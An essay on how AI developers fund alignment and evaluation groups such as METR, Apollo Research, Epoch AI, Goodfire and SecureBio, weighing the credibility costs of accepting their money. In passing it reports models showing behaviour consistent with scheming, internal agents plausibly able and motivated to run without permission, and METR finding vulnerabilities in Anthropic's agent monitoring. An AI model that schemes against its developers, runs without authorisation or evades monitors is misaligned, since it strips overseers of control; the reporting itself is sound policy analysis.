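# Money from AI developers and the credibility of alignment organisations

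## How alignment organisations are paid and what makes them dependent

Alignment organisations research or assess whether AI systems do what people intend. They are separate from the developers whose systems they study, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Many rely on these developers for contracts, grants, free computing or permission to test a model before its release. Researchers and donors disagree about when this reliance makes a group lose credibility and funders, and about what a group achieves by turning the money down.

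Some alignment organisations test AI models, while others train researchers or work on theory. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer and whether anyone would catch an agent that did something no human intended. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes the field's drift away from universities largely to cost and speed, reporting that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The evaluation field remains tiny, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

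A test of an unreleased model is of little use unless other people believe the result. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because they do not have the model, so a legislator deciding whether to regulate, or a reporter deciding whether to raise the alarm, has to take the evaluator's word for what happened. Some alignment research can be checked regardless of who paid for it. A mathematician can check a proof, and anyone with the hardware can rerun an experiment on a freely downloadable model. The dispute about developers' money is therefore mostly about evaluators. It became more pressing in September 2026, when executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge that included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators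 or how much they would be allowed to see.

### Seven kinds of support

Under a service contract, a developer pays a group for a defined piece of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or in credits for using its models, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. It also prints contract excerpts that require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research from the work. *Funders*, a page by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including a 2026 audit for OpenAI of the data in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The page does not give the fees, but it says that Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so as not to subsidise its partners, and that before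 taking a job Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial independence.

Contracts can also change an organisation's structure. Apollo Research tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions). In January 2026 it left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit could not meet the growing demand for its research and evaluations. It now has investors, a product team and some philanthropic support, and it still works with the companies whose models it evaluates.

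Developer grants are looser, since the recipient owes research but no particular service. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. That is about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of just over £27 million. The fund typically gives individual projects between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI says it has no influence on the selection. An intermediary like this gives the researcher some independence from the developer, though that independence can weaken. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, and was first run by an outside body, the Meridian Institute. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which those four companies founded,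 has managed the fund directly since then.

In-kind support means free model use, computing credits or office space in place of cash. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex. MATS's *Financial Transparency* estimates the value of this access at $120,000. The figure is hard to interpret because a developer may spend far less to provide such access than the recipient would have paid for it. A gift that costs the developer little can therefore still matter a good deal to the recipient.

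Access, meaning permission to test unreleased models or to see a developer's internal records, staff and systems, has no list price. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. Developers also limit testing time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model after agreeing on five. A voluntary standard among evaluators describes 20 as often necessary.

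The philanthropic grants are larger than the developer payments above. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, gave Epoch AI $22,732,096 in October 2026, about three times OpenAI's total contribution to the Alignment Project.

Gifts from AI developers' employees are hard to classify as either philanthropy or developer money. The employee gives privately, but both the wealth and the employee's view of what a fair assessment looks like may come from the company being assessed. METR now refuses such gifts, but Barnes once described it as open to them if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers, and she listed them among its conflicting incentives.

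Governments also fund alignment organisations, through grants and contracts. METR earns a small part of its income from technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, and Epoch did consulting work for the same office in 2026. Neither gives the amount. Government money can be mixed with money from AI developers. OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project, which looks like a British government programme, so a researcher who wins £500,000 from it is partly funded by OpenAI.

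### Three tests of dependence

A list of payers does not yet tell anyone how dependent a group is. Dependence is better understood as the damage a payer could do by walking away, and three questions get at most of it:

1. What share of the group's income comes from this one source?
2. How fast could the group replace that income?
3. Can the payer also withhold something else that the group needs?

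Alder and Birch are two invented groups, each with a budget of $5 million a year. Alder gets 20% of its income, $1 million, from a contract with a single developer and the rest from several foundations. It studies only released models, which it buys like any other customer. Birch takes no developer money, but all its data come from one developer, which lets Birch's staff read internal logs and test models before release.

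Suppose each group publishes something harsh and the developer ends the relationship. Alder loses $1 million a year. If it holds reserves worth six months of spending, or $2.5 million, it can cover that loss for two and a half years while it looks for another funder. The developer has nothing else to take away, since Alder can still buy the models. Birch loses no income and can pay all its staff, but they have nothing to work on, and no other supplier holds that developer's logs. Birch is therefore more dependent than Alder, even though it does perfectly on both questions about income.

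The verdict depends on the details. If Alder's contract also brought early access, it could lose both the fee and the access in one quarrel. If Birch could switch to released models within a few months, it would be much less exposed. Birch may also have some leverage, because a developer that expels a respected evaluator has to explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project and sits on Apollo Research's board, doubts that evaluators have much leverage. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In any case, Birch can use this leverage only if it is contractually free to tell the public what happened.

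The three questions apply to other funders as well as to developers. Epoch AI lists amounts for about $50 million in donations since 2022, and roughly 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch also has contract income, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower, but Epoch still relies heavily on one donor, and few others could give as much. Unlike a developer, Coefficient does not build the models that Epoch reports on. Epoch has reason to worry about displeasing Coefficient, but that worry does not obviously push it towards more favourable findings about any developer, unless the donor has a stake in one, as some large funders do.

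The tests also miss individuals' conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about reliance on regular contracts from one company, which the question about income share covers. They also warn about assessors who hold shares in a developer or later take a job at a company they evaluated. A group's finances could raise no concerns even if all its staff hoped to work soon for a developer such as OpenAI.

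### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance, and a group can have either without the other. A group is independent in fact if its findings would be the same whoever paid for them. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider has no good reason to suspect that the findings depend on who paid.

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, is the standard case of failure in fact. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and, by Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud when they appeared. The example is imperfect because anyone who had thought hard about the consulting fees had grounds for suspicion. But the market as a whole trusted the audited accounts until the company collapsed, and that trust made the failure so expensive. Koivula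 and Tlaie conclude that financial dependence undermines oversight, but one scandal is limited evidence for such a general claim.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer with some of the access that employees have. Soon afterwards, before any of the four had published a finding from the new programme, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they spoke to. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group accepts no payment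 for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks, decides on requests for further access and may request redactions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. That limits what an assessor can know, but an honest assessor can report the limit. Control over staff and redactions, by contrast, gives the developer a way to shape the findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was more favourable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calling the partners credible and the investigations valuable, while agreeing that the access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Some readers therefore thought the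 assessors did not look independent before anyone had findings by which to judge whether they were.

### The feared sequence

People who worry about developer money usually have a downward spiral in mind, though they rarely write it out. It has five steps:

1. An alignment organisation takes money from a developer.
2. Its conduct changes, or outsiders suspect that it has.
3. Readers discount its findings.
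4. Donors who valued those findings leave.
5. The group needs the developer more than it did before, which puts more pressure on its conduct.

Alder shows how a developer's share of funding could grow. It starts with $1 million from the developer and $4 million from donors. If the donors withdraw half their money, Alder has $3 million, and the developer's share rises from a fifth to a third even though the developer pays no more than before. If the developer then replaces the missing $2 million, its share rises to 60%.

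Each link in this chain is an empirical claim that could be false. Money might not alter what researchers measure, write or leave out; studies of sponsored research in other fields have measured this. Readers might not know who paid, or might not care. Donors tend to know a group better than newspaper readers do, so they might still trust it after the public stops. They could also leave because a group with a paying customer no longer seems to need them, rather than because they distrust it. And a group that loses donors might shrink, or find a government contract, before it relies more on the developer. If, for illustration, each of the four steps after the payment had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the full spiral would happen about 24% of the time.

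That figure understates the risk in one respect, because the sequence can do the most harm when it stops early. If a group softens its reports and nobody suspects, readers keep trusting it, donors keep giving, and the public relies on assurances it should have ignored. Suspicion also does harm when the group's conduct hasn't changed, because people then ignore accurate warnings.

People take one of three positions, depending largely on how they rate these claims. Some think alignment organisations should refuse developer money, because they expect the loss of trust to outweigh the value of the money. Others would accept it under published terms, because they think a group can stay both honest and believed if it discloses its contracts and keeps control of its findings. A third group would change who pays, so that assessors get their money from a government, a levy or a pooled fund rather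 than directly from the developers they assess.

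## The case for refusing developers' money

A person can want alignment organisations to refuse developers' money without thinking that it corrupts everyone who takes it. The argument depends on what readers are able to see, and its premises are these:

- An assessment of an AI model does good only if the people who have to act on it believe it.
- Those people can't observe bias directly, so they judge the assessors by their incentives.
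- An outsider can cheaply check whether a group takes developers' money, but can't check whether the group's internal safeguards against bias work.

If all of that is right, refusing the money earns a group trust that no internal safeguard could earn.

METR is the most prominent group to act on this reasoning. Its own statements are looser than the list above but include most of the same points. In a fundraising post for METR, Barnes wrote that its concern for independence and trustworthiness affects how it does research and whose money it will take. She described part of its job as judging developers' increasingly complicated arguments about the safety of their own models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy.

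### What readers can infer from the payer

An assessment can do some good even if people don't believe it. METR's *Updates* describes a project, published in March 2026, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix those whether or not anyone outside the company trusted METR. Belief matters when outsiders have to take an assessment on trust.

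A payment from a developer can make an evaluator's safety report less credible even if the evaluator did nothing wrong. Suppose a reader initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An honest evaluator gets the answer right 90% of the time, while a captured one calls every model safe. If the reader puts the chance of capture at *c*, then after a report that the model is safe, the probability that it is safe is (0.9 + 0.1*c*) / (1 + *c*). That is 90% with no chance of capture, 86% with a 5% chance, and 72% with a 30% chance. So if news of a payment raises the reader's suspicion from 5% to 30%, the chance that the model is dangerous roughly doubles, from 14% to 28%.

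The same calculation gives less support for refusal when the evaluator issues a warning. A captured evaluator in this example never calls a model dangerous, so a reader knows that any warning came from an honest one and can be 90% confident in it, however high *c* was. By this reasoning, developer money makes a group less credible only when the group has something reassuring to report. (Real readers may be cruder and ignore everything from a group they distrust.) Warnings are more likely to raise the opposite suspicion, that a group or its donors want people to be alarmed. Refusing developers' money does not reduce that suspicion and could strengthen it, because philanthropists who worry about AI then have to supply more of the budget.

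Money may also not be the incentive that readers should watch most closely. Barnes signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left, and later wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought the biggest pressures against criticising developers were confidentiality agreements, the developers' informal power to make life harder for colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. A group that refuses developers' money can still face all of these pressures, particularly if it depends on developers for access.

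The claim that checking is easy holds up better, though not completely. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces the main figures from METR's 2024 tax filing. They include no income from services, as one would expect of an evaluator that doesn't charge developers. But 99.7% of METR's revenue that year came from contributions, and American charities don't have to publish their donors' names. A suspicious reader can rule out fees in a few minutes, but must then take METR's word that no developer made a gift. That word carries some weight, because people at the developer would know about a secret gift and any of them could expose it.

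To trust a group that takes developers' money and promises to stay honest, a reader would need to know who can edit its reports, whether it hopes for another contract next year, and whether anyone inside has ever published something that lost it a client. A conflict-of-interest policy answers little of this, because a captured group can publish the same policy as an honest one. Other safeguards may still earn trust. A group that publishes its contracts in full, or releases enough material for others to rerun its tests, gives outsiders something to check, as refusal does, though refusal is simpler.

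Refusing a developer's money removes one incentive to please the developer, which is enough for the argument whether or not the refusal shows good character. Giving up income is some evidence that a group cares about the truth, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the group gives up. A group with generous donors loses little by refusing, so its refusal is weak evidence about its character.

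### METR's rules and how they tightened

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that donations pay for its work apart from the small European contract. METR's *Featured Research* adds that the group takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include tests of new models and reviews of developers' own safety reports. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees also covers donations made "at the direction of" an employee, which presumably includes money that an employee asks a foundation or charitable account to send.

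METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers the conflicts that refusing developers' money doesn't remove. METR calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its highest priority, and commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant assessment.

The largest of these is free model use. METR accepts what it calls "significant" free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. The Indian Express' profile of METR, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, says the group receives them in exchange for helping to test the companies' models, which makes them sound like a fee in kind. But Barnes said that several developers give METR continuing free access for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. In October 2026 Anthropic also provided work laptops and office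 space for six METR researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR's rule draws the line at cash because that line is easy to see. METR can't pay rent or bonuses with free tokens, but the economic difference between tokens and cash is smaller than it looks. If METR would otherwise have bought $1 million of model use, $1 million of free tokens leaves it with $1 million more for salaries.

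METR's rules on developers' money have tightened over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it computing credits and some non-public access, and called its evaluations with them informal pilots. Barnes wrote in her fundraising post that METR had not accepted payment from developers "for running evaluations", which on its face does not rule out other kinds of payment. At the time, METR allowed gifts from developers' employees under the conditions described earlier. Its current wording excludes any kind of funding from AI companies, and it now bans gifts from developers' employees.

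The old ceiling on those gifts, half of METR's funding, was high. Applied to METR's contributions in 2024, it would have allowed the staff of the companies METR evaluates to give almost $6.8 million in one year. To judge whether that mattered, a reader would have needed to know how much they gave, which companies they worked for and how senior they were. A ban makes these questions unnecessary, so the change fits the argument about ease of checking very well. It's unclear whether that was METR's motive, because the group announces the ban to donors in a parenthesis and doesn't explain why it replaced the earlier rule. METR may have found enough other donors to afford the ban.

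The ban, as METR words it for donors, covers developers' employees but doesn't mention people who have left a developer and kept their shares. METR also recommends giving through every.org, a donation platform that passes gifts on in batches, so keeping out small gifts from employees probably depends partly on donors reading the notice. Donors outside the developers can also bring complications. For example, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered a September 2026 dispute about Anthropic shares behind METR's funding, but did not verify the allegations.

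Barnes applied a similar standard to herself. She sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work, a phrase that matches the accountants' distinction between independence in fact and in appearance. The sale took some time because OpenAI gave her only occasional opportunities to sell, and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021, she had already made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity.

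METR also argues that independent funding has been crucial to its ability to pursue the most promising research directions. This reason for refusing developers' money is in some ways stronger than the one about credibility, since it would hold even if every reader trusted the group completely. A developer that pays for evaluations will tend to pay for those it wants. METR ran a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them, and it is hard to see why a company that sells such tools would have commissioned it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the group also assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single study, and found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale. A group funded by developers'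 contracts could have proposed the same study, but it would have needed four clients to agree to it.

### What refusal costs

METR needs people who understand how developers train their models and build their safeguards, and those people can usually get a job at a developer. Barnes wrote that METR therefore competes directly with developers for staff. She said that hiring was the main constraint on METR's work and that fundraising constrained hiring, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". So donors who support an evaluator that refuses developers' money are paying salaries that the developers' spending has driven up.

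Pay has risen quickly. In 2024 the most that METR itself paid any of the staff listed in its tax filing was $243,560, though some also received pay from a related organisation. By September 2026 its job advertisements offered up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI companies. That comparison leaves out shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer and which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing developer.

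Barnes told Business Insider, in an interview relayed by Business Standard, that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds, and that it was short of talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees at the time. For METR, at least, refusing developers' money no longer seems to limit its size.

When an evaluator works for free, donors also bear a cost that METR's accounts don't show, because they pay for something the developer would otherwise have to buy or do without. Epoch AI charges its clients partly to avoid subsidising them. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Protos, and could easily afford its own testing. A donor who pays for it anyway is paying for the evaluator's independence. That may well be worth the price, but the same donation could have paid for work that no company would ever fund.

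### The money METR has raised

METR has raised a great deal without developers' money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about five times its contributions for all of 2024, which were $13,603,035 according to ProPublica. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough to cover roughly eight months of spending at that rate.

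The comparison makes METR's fundraising look somewhat stronger than it was, because a commitment is a promise and may cover several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced in October that the group would receive about $17 million, out of some $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. The Audacious Project is a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. That $17 million is more than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so at least part of it must belong to other years. Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual figure of $142 million, but this assumes that METR could repeat an exceptional half-year straight away.

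Even spread over several years, $71 million is a large sum for a group of METR's size. If 35 employees cost an average of $350,000 each per year, an illustrative figure, payroll would be about $12 million a year, and the money would cover it for nearly six years. Computing would normally be another large expense, but developers supply much of what METR uses free of charge.

METR names more than a dozen funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its funding appears much more diverse than Epoch AI's, which comes mainly from Coefficient Giving. But METR doesn't list how much each funder gives, so one of them could still provide most of the money.

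It is also unclear how much refusing developers' money contributed to METR's success. METR tells donors that its independence is a reason to give, and some of them may agree. But Coefficient made Epoch a large grant in October 2026 despite Epoch's contracts with developers, so taking developers' money does not rule out large philanthropic grants. METR's success shows that it can afford to refuse developers' money, not that refusing attracts donors.

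### Whether less famous groups could do the same

METR is unusually well known for a research group with about 30 staff. Its chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has reached Wall Street investors as well as AI researchers, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told the newspaper for its April 2026 profile that the work had been "hugely influential". Few groups of that size have comparable work to show a foundation.

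The chart can't be the whole explanation, because METR published it in March 2025, five months after the Audacious money came. But METR already had an unusual record when it got the money. It had assessed GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when hardly anyone outside the developers was doing such work, and later tested GPT-4o and o1-preview with OpenAI's cooperation. A group that starts now has to persuade donors that it adds something to what METR already does, and persuade developers to spend time on it.

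If 30 evaluators each needed what METR received in contributions in 2024, philanthropists would have to find about $408 million a year. They might manage it, because several of them are very rich. Still, one group's ability to live on donations is little evidence that the whole field could. The groups for which refusal went badly are also harder to find, since an organisation that turns down a contract and then runs out of money rarely publishes a funding update.

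Outside AI, the American product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports has kept a similar rule for decades. It takes no advertising and buys the products it tests, so that manufacturers have no hold over its ratings. It can do this because millions of people pay to read the ratings before they buy a car or a washing machine. Most readers of AI evaluations are legislators, officials and reporters, who expect to get them free. An evaluator that refuses developers' money therefore needs funding from philanthropists or a government. It also can't buy a model for testing before the developer releases it.

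Some groups refuse payment only for particular jobs, as Transluce did for its pilot at OpenAI. Apollo Research reached the opposite conclusion to METR. It argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as in larger and older industries. Apollo relies on internal conflict-of-interest and publication norms to protect its findings but, on the argument for refusal, outsiders have no good way to check such safeguards.

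## The case for accepting developers' money under published terms

One reason to charge developers for assessments is that developers create the need for them by training new models. Somebody has to find out whether each new model is dangerous, so testing is part of the cost of making it. On this view, METR subsidises some of the richest companies in the world by assessing their models for free.

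Clients also pay for independent assessment in fields where it is long established. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from a US government agency, finds that companies' self-assessments are unlikely to be enough and calls independence "foundational to auditing in other fields". Yet listed companies pay the accountants who audit them. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress kept that arrangement but added safeguards. Its 2002 reform barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and created a regulator to inspect audit firms. This is some evidence that safeguards can manage the conflict of interest without ending the payment. The precedent is weaker for AI, because the law imposes the accountants' safeguards, whereas an AI evaluator has to negotiate its safeguards with the client they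 should restrain.

Philanthropy may also be too small or too erratic to fund alignment organisations adequately. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for assessments "unpredictable and insufficient", and Apollo's early experience supports this view. Apollo Research (2024) reported that fundraising in its first year had taken far more of its leaders' time than they expected. It couldn't make job offers quickly enough or match the salaries that candidates wanted, and some candidates went to industry. In an update that December, Apollo Research (2024) said it had solved most of its first-year problems but was still looking for donors who would commit to seven-figure sums over the long term.

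Even if donations were plentiful, donors would have to consider what else their money could buy. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million and a developer is willing to pay. A donor who lets the developer pay can spend the $1 million on research that no company would buy. The assessment may be worth less when the developer pays for it, but the developer should still pay if the other research is worth more than the value lost. For example, if the other research is worth half as much as a donor-funded assessment, the developer should pay unless its payment destroys more than half of the assessment's value.

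So a supporter of acceptance can admit that developer money does some harm. But the calculation assumes that the donor spends the $1 million on other useful research. The estimate of *d* also needs care, because *d* can be greater than 1. For example, a compromised report that persuades a government to leave a dangerous model on the market is worse than no report.

Supporters' weakest argument is that developers are more likely to use work they have paid for, since they will have decided what they want to know and assigned staff to help. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) shows a developer using an outsider's work. OpenAI and Apollo jointly developed tests for scheming and found behaviour consistent with it in several leading models, and OpenAI reported stress tests of an early method for reducing it. But cooperation may have mattered more than any fee. METR took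 no money from Anthropic when it found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and Anthropic had as much reason to fix them as if it had paid. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims and add expertise that it lacks, but a developer can want both from an assessor it doesn't pay.

### How Apollo Research earns its money

Apollo's early funding was mainly philanthropic. It included a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recorded in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. By May 2024 Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts. It had also tested a service that lets customers retrain OpenAI's models, and had advised an unnamed developer on the part of its safety policy about deceptive models. Apollo did not say whether either job was one of the commercial contracts.

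Since it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, Apollo has also had shareholders. It names ten investors in its first funding round, which the venture firm 50Y led, and none of them is an AI developer. Philanthropists still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second seat on the same terms if the board grows to six. Kokotajlo holds the reserved seat and has a mandate to object, but the other two directors can outvote him.

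Apollo's commercial product is Watcher, software that supervises AI agents as they write code. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one version blocks or redirects an agent in real time, while another lets a security team study what its agents have done. Apollo planned to sell first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", so a developer could buy both an assessment and software from Apollo, much as Enron bought both auditing and consulting from Arthur Andersen.

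The product could also bias Apollo in the other direction, because a company that sells monitoring software gains if it reports that existing monitoring is poor. Apollo's current work at OpenAI includes judging whether the company's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. There is no evidence that either incentive has affected Apollo's findings. In January Apollo described its product team as separate from its research, but by May its monitoring team included both researchers and product staff, who drew on each other's work.

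Developers probably pay for at least some of Apollo Research's assessments. Apollo says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market value, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. But Apollo doesn't disclose in these policies and updates which developers pay, how much, or what share of its income they provide, so outsiders can't tell how badly it would suffer if its largest client left.

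### Goodfire and its investors

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco that studies interpretability, or what happens inside an AI model. Most of its known funding has come from investors. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire reported a $50 million round led by Menlo Ventures, in which Anthropic took part. It announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Investors in that round included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Juniper Ventures, which also owns part of Apollo.

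Goodfire sells a platform that lets customers inspect a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. It has worked with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and says it used interpretability to halve the rate at which a language model hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact. Much of this business is helping companies build better models. That may make the models safer, but it isn't an audit. Investors have valued Goodfire at more than a billion dollars, and presumably expect it to find many more such customers.

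Goodfire's work at OpenAI is similar. Its researchers analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro reported that Goodfire will publish what it discovers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire has not disclosed whether OpenAI pays for it.

Ownership could matter more than any fee. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. The price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in its last announced round, so its shareholders could gain far more from a sale than from an assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale, which might mean to the public or to its shareholders.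 Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, also has a stake in Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI. An outsider can't easily tell which way these interests would bias a finding. If Goodfire adopted Apollo's rule against investments from companies it evaluates, it would at least be kept from assessing Anthropic.

### A contractor that tests for biological risk

SecureBio says that it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and states in every public report whether it received any. It doesn't promise to publish the amount. A group that only recovers its costs has less to lose than one that charges a market price, because it makes no profit on the job, but its salaries may still depend on the next client.

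SecureBio also guards against cheating unrelated to payment. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them, and the score would then be a poor measure of what the model can do. SecureBio therefore keeps a separate set of tasks that it shows to nobody outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on these, those other tasks may have been in its training data. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't work on individual tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

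### Grants from developers

Developers also fund outside research other than assessments. In December 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme in partnership with Schmidt, for research on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. University groups, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, after which the programme was named, so applicants who wanted long-term support had good reason to look for another funder as well.

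The closest successor to OpenAI's 2023 Fast Grants is its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. The sum is smaller, but the British institute that runs the fund chooses the recipients, whereas OpenAI chose the Fast Grants recipients itself. A researcher who wants a second grant therefore has to impress the institute, regardless of what OpenAI thought of their earlier work.

Anthropic has kept more control over the money it gives. In July 2024 it invited outside groups to apply for funding to develop new tests of AI models, and its fellowship programme pays researchers to work on safety projects with mentors from its staff. Such programmes can train people and produce good research, but a developer that chooses and supervises projects can steer researchers away from questions it would rather avoid.

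Grants from developers do the least damage when other people can check the work, as with a mathematical proof. A grant to an evaluator is harder to defend. A fee at least pays for a defined job at a market price, whereas a developer can give or withhold a grant for almost any reason. This may be why Apollo accepts fees from companies it evaluates but refuses their grants.

### Terms that protect an assessor

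Freedom to publish unfavourable results prevents a developer from burying a report. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published don't offer that freedom, because they require its written approval for research from the work. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when the results are suitable for the public, partly so that nobody takes its findings out of context. But a group that is free to publish can still soften its conclusions in the hope of more work, or agree at the start to test only what the developer expects to go well.

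That freedom needs some limit on redaction, or the developer could let a report be published with the damaging parts removed. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them hide poor performance, and it tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows a similar principle. However, a fact can be both a trade secret and embarrassing. A reader who learns that the evidence for a conclusion is confidential still has to trust the assessor.

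If reports name the payer and the amount, readers don't have to discover the relationship themselves. *Audit Cards* (2025) drew on 28 earlier works to propose that reports on AI evaluations describe who the auditor is, what resources it had and what protected the integrity of the process. The amount matters because a $2 million fee is a much greater threat to the independence of a group with a $4 million budget than a $20,000 fee is. Timing matters too, as Epoch AI found when it disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath late. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please the payer, though, and readers must still work out how much to discount the findings.

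Fixing the fee in advance, regardless of the results, rules out the crudest kind of bribe. Apollo, SecureBio and OpenAI all say that they reject payment by result, so this is the least controversial of the terms. It has a small drawback, since an assessor that gets the same fee for 100 hours of testing as for 500 has a reason to stop early. The contract can require a minimum amount of testing, but it can't make the assessor curious enough to look further.

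A cap on any one client's share of income keeps a single developer from threatening a group's survival. The international ethics code for accountants treats a publicly listed audit client that supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running as a threat to independence. Neither Apollo nor SecureBio mentions a cap in its published principles. A cap would be hard for a small evaluator to meet, because there are few developers to sell to. A cap also doesn't address interests that the clients share. A group that gets a fifth of its income from each of five developers could survive losing any one of them, but all its money would still come from the industry.

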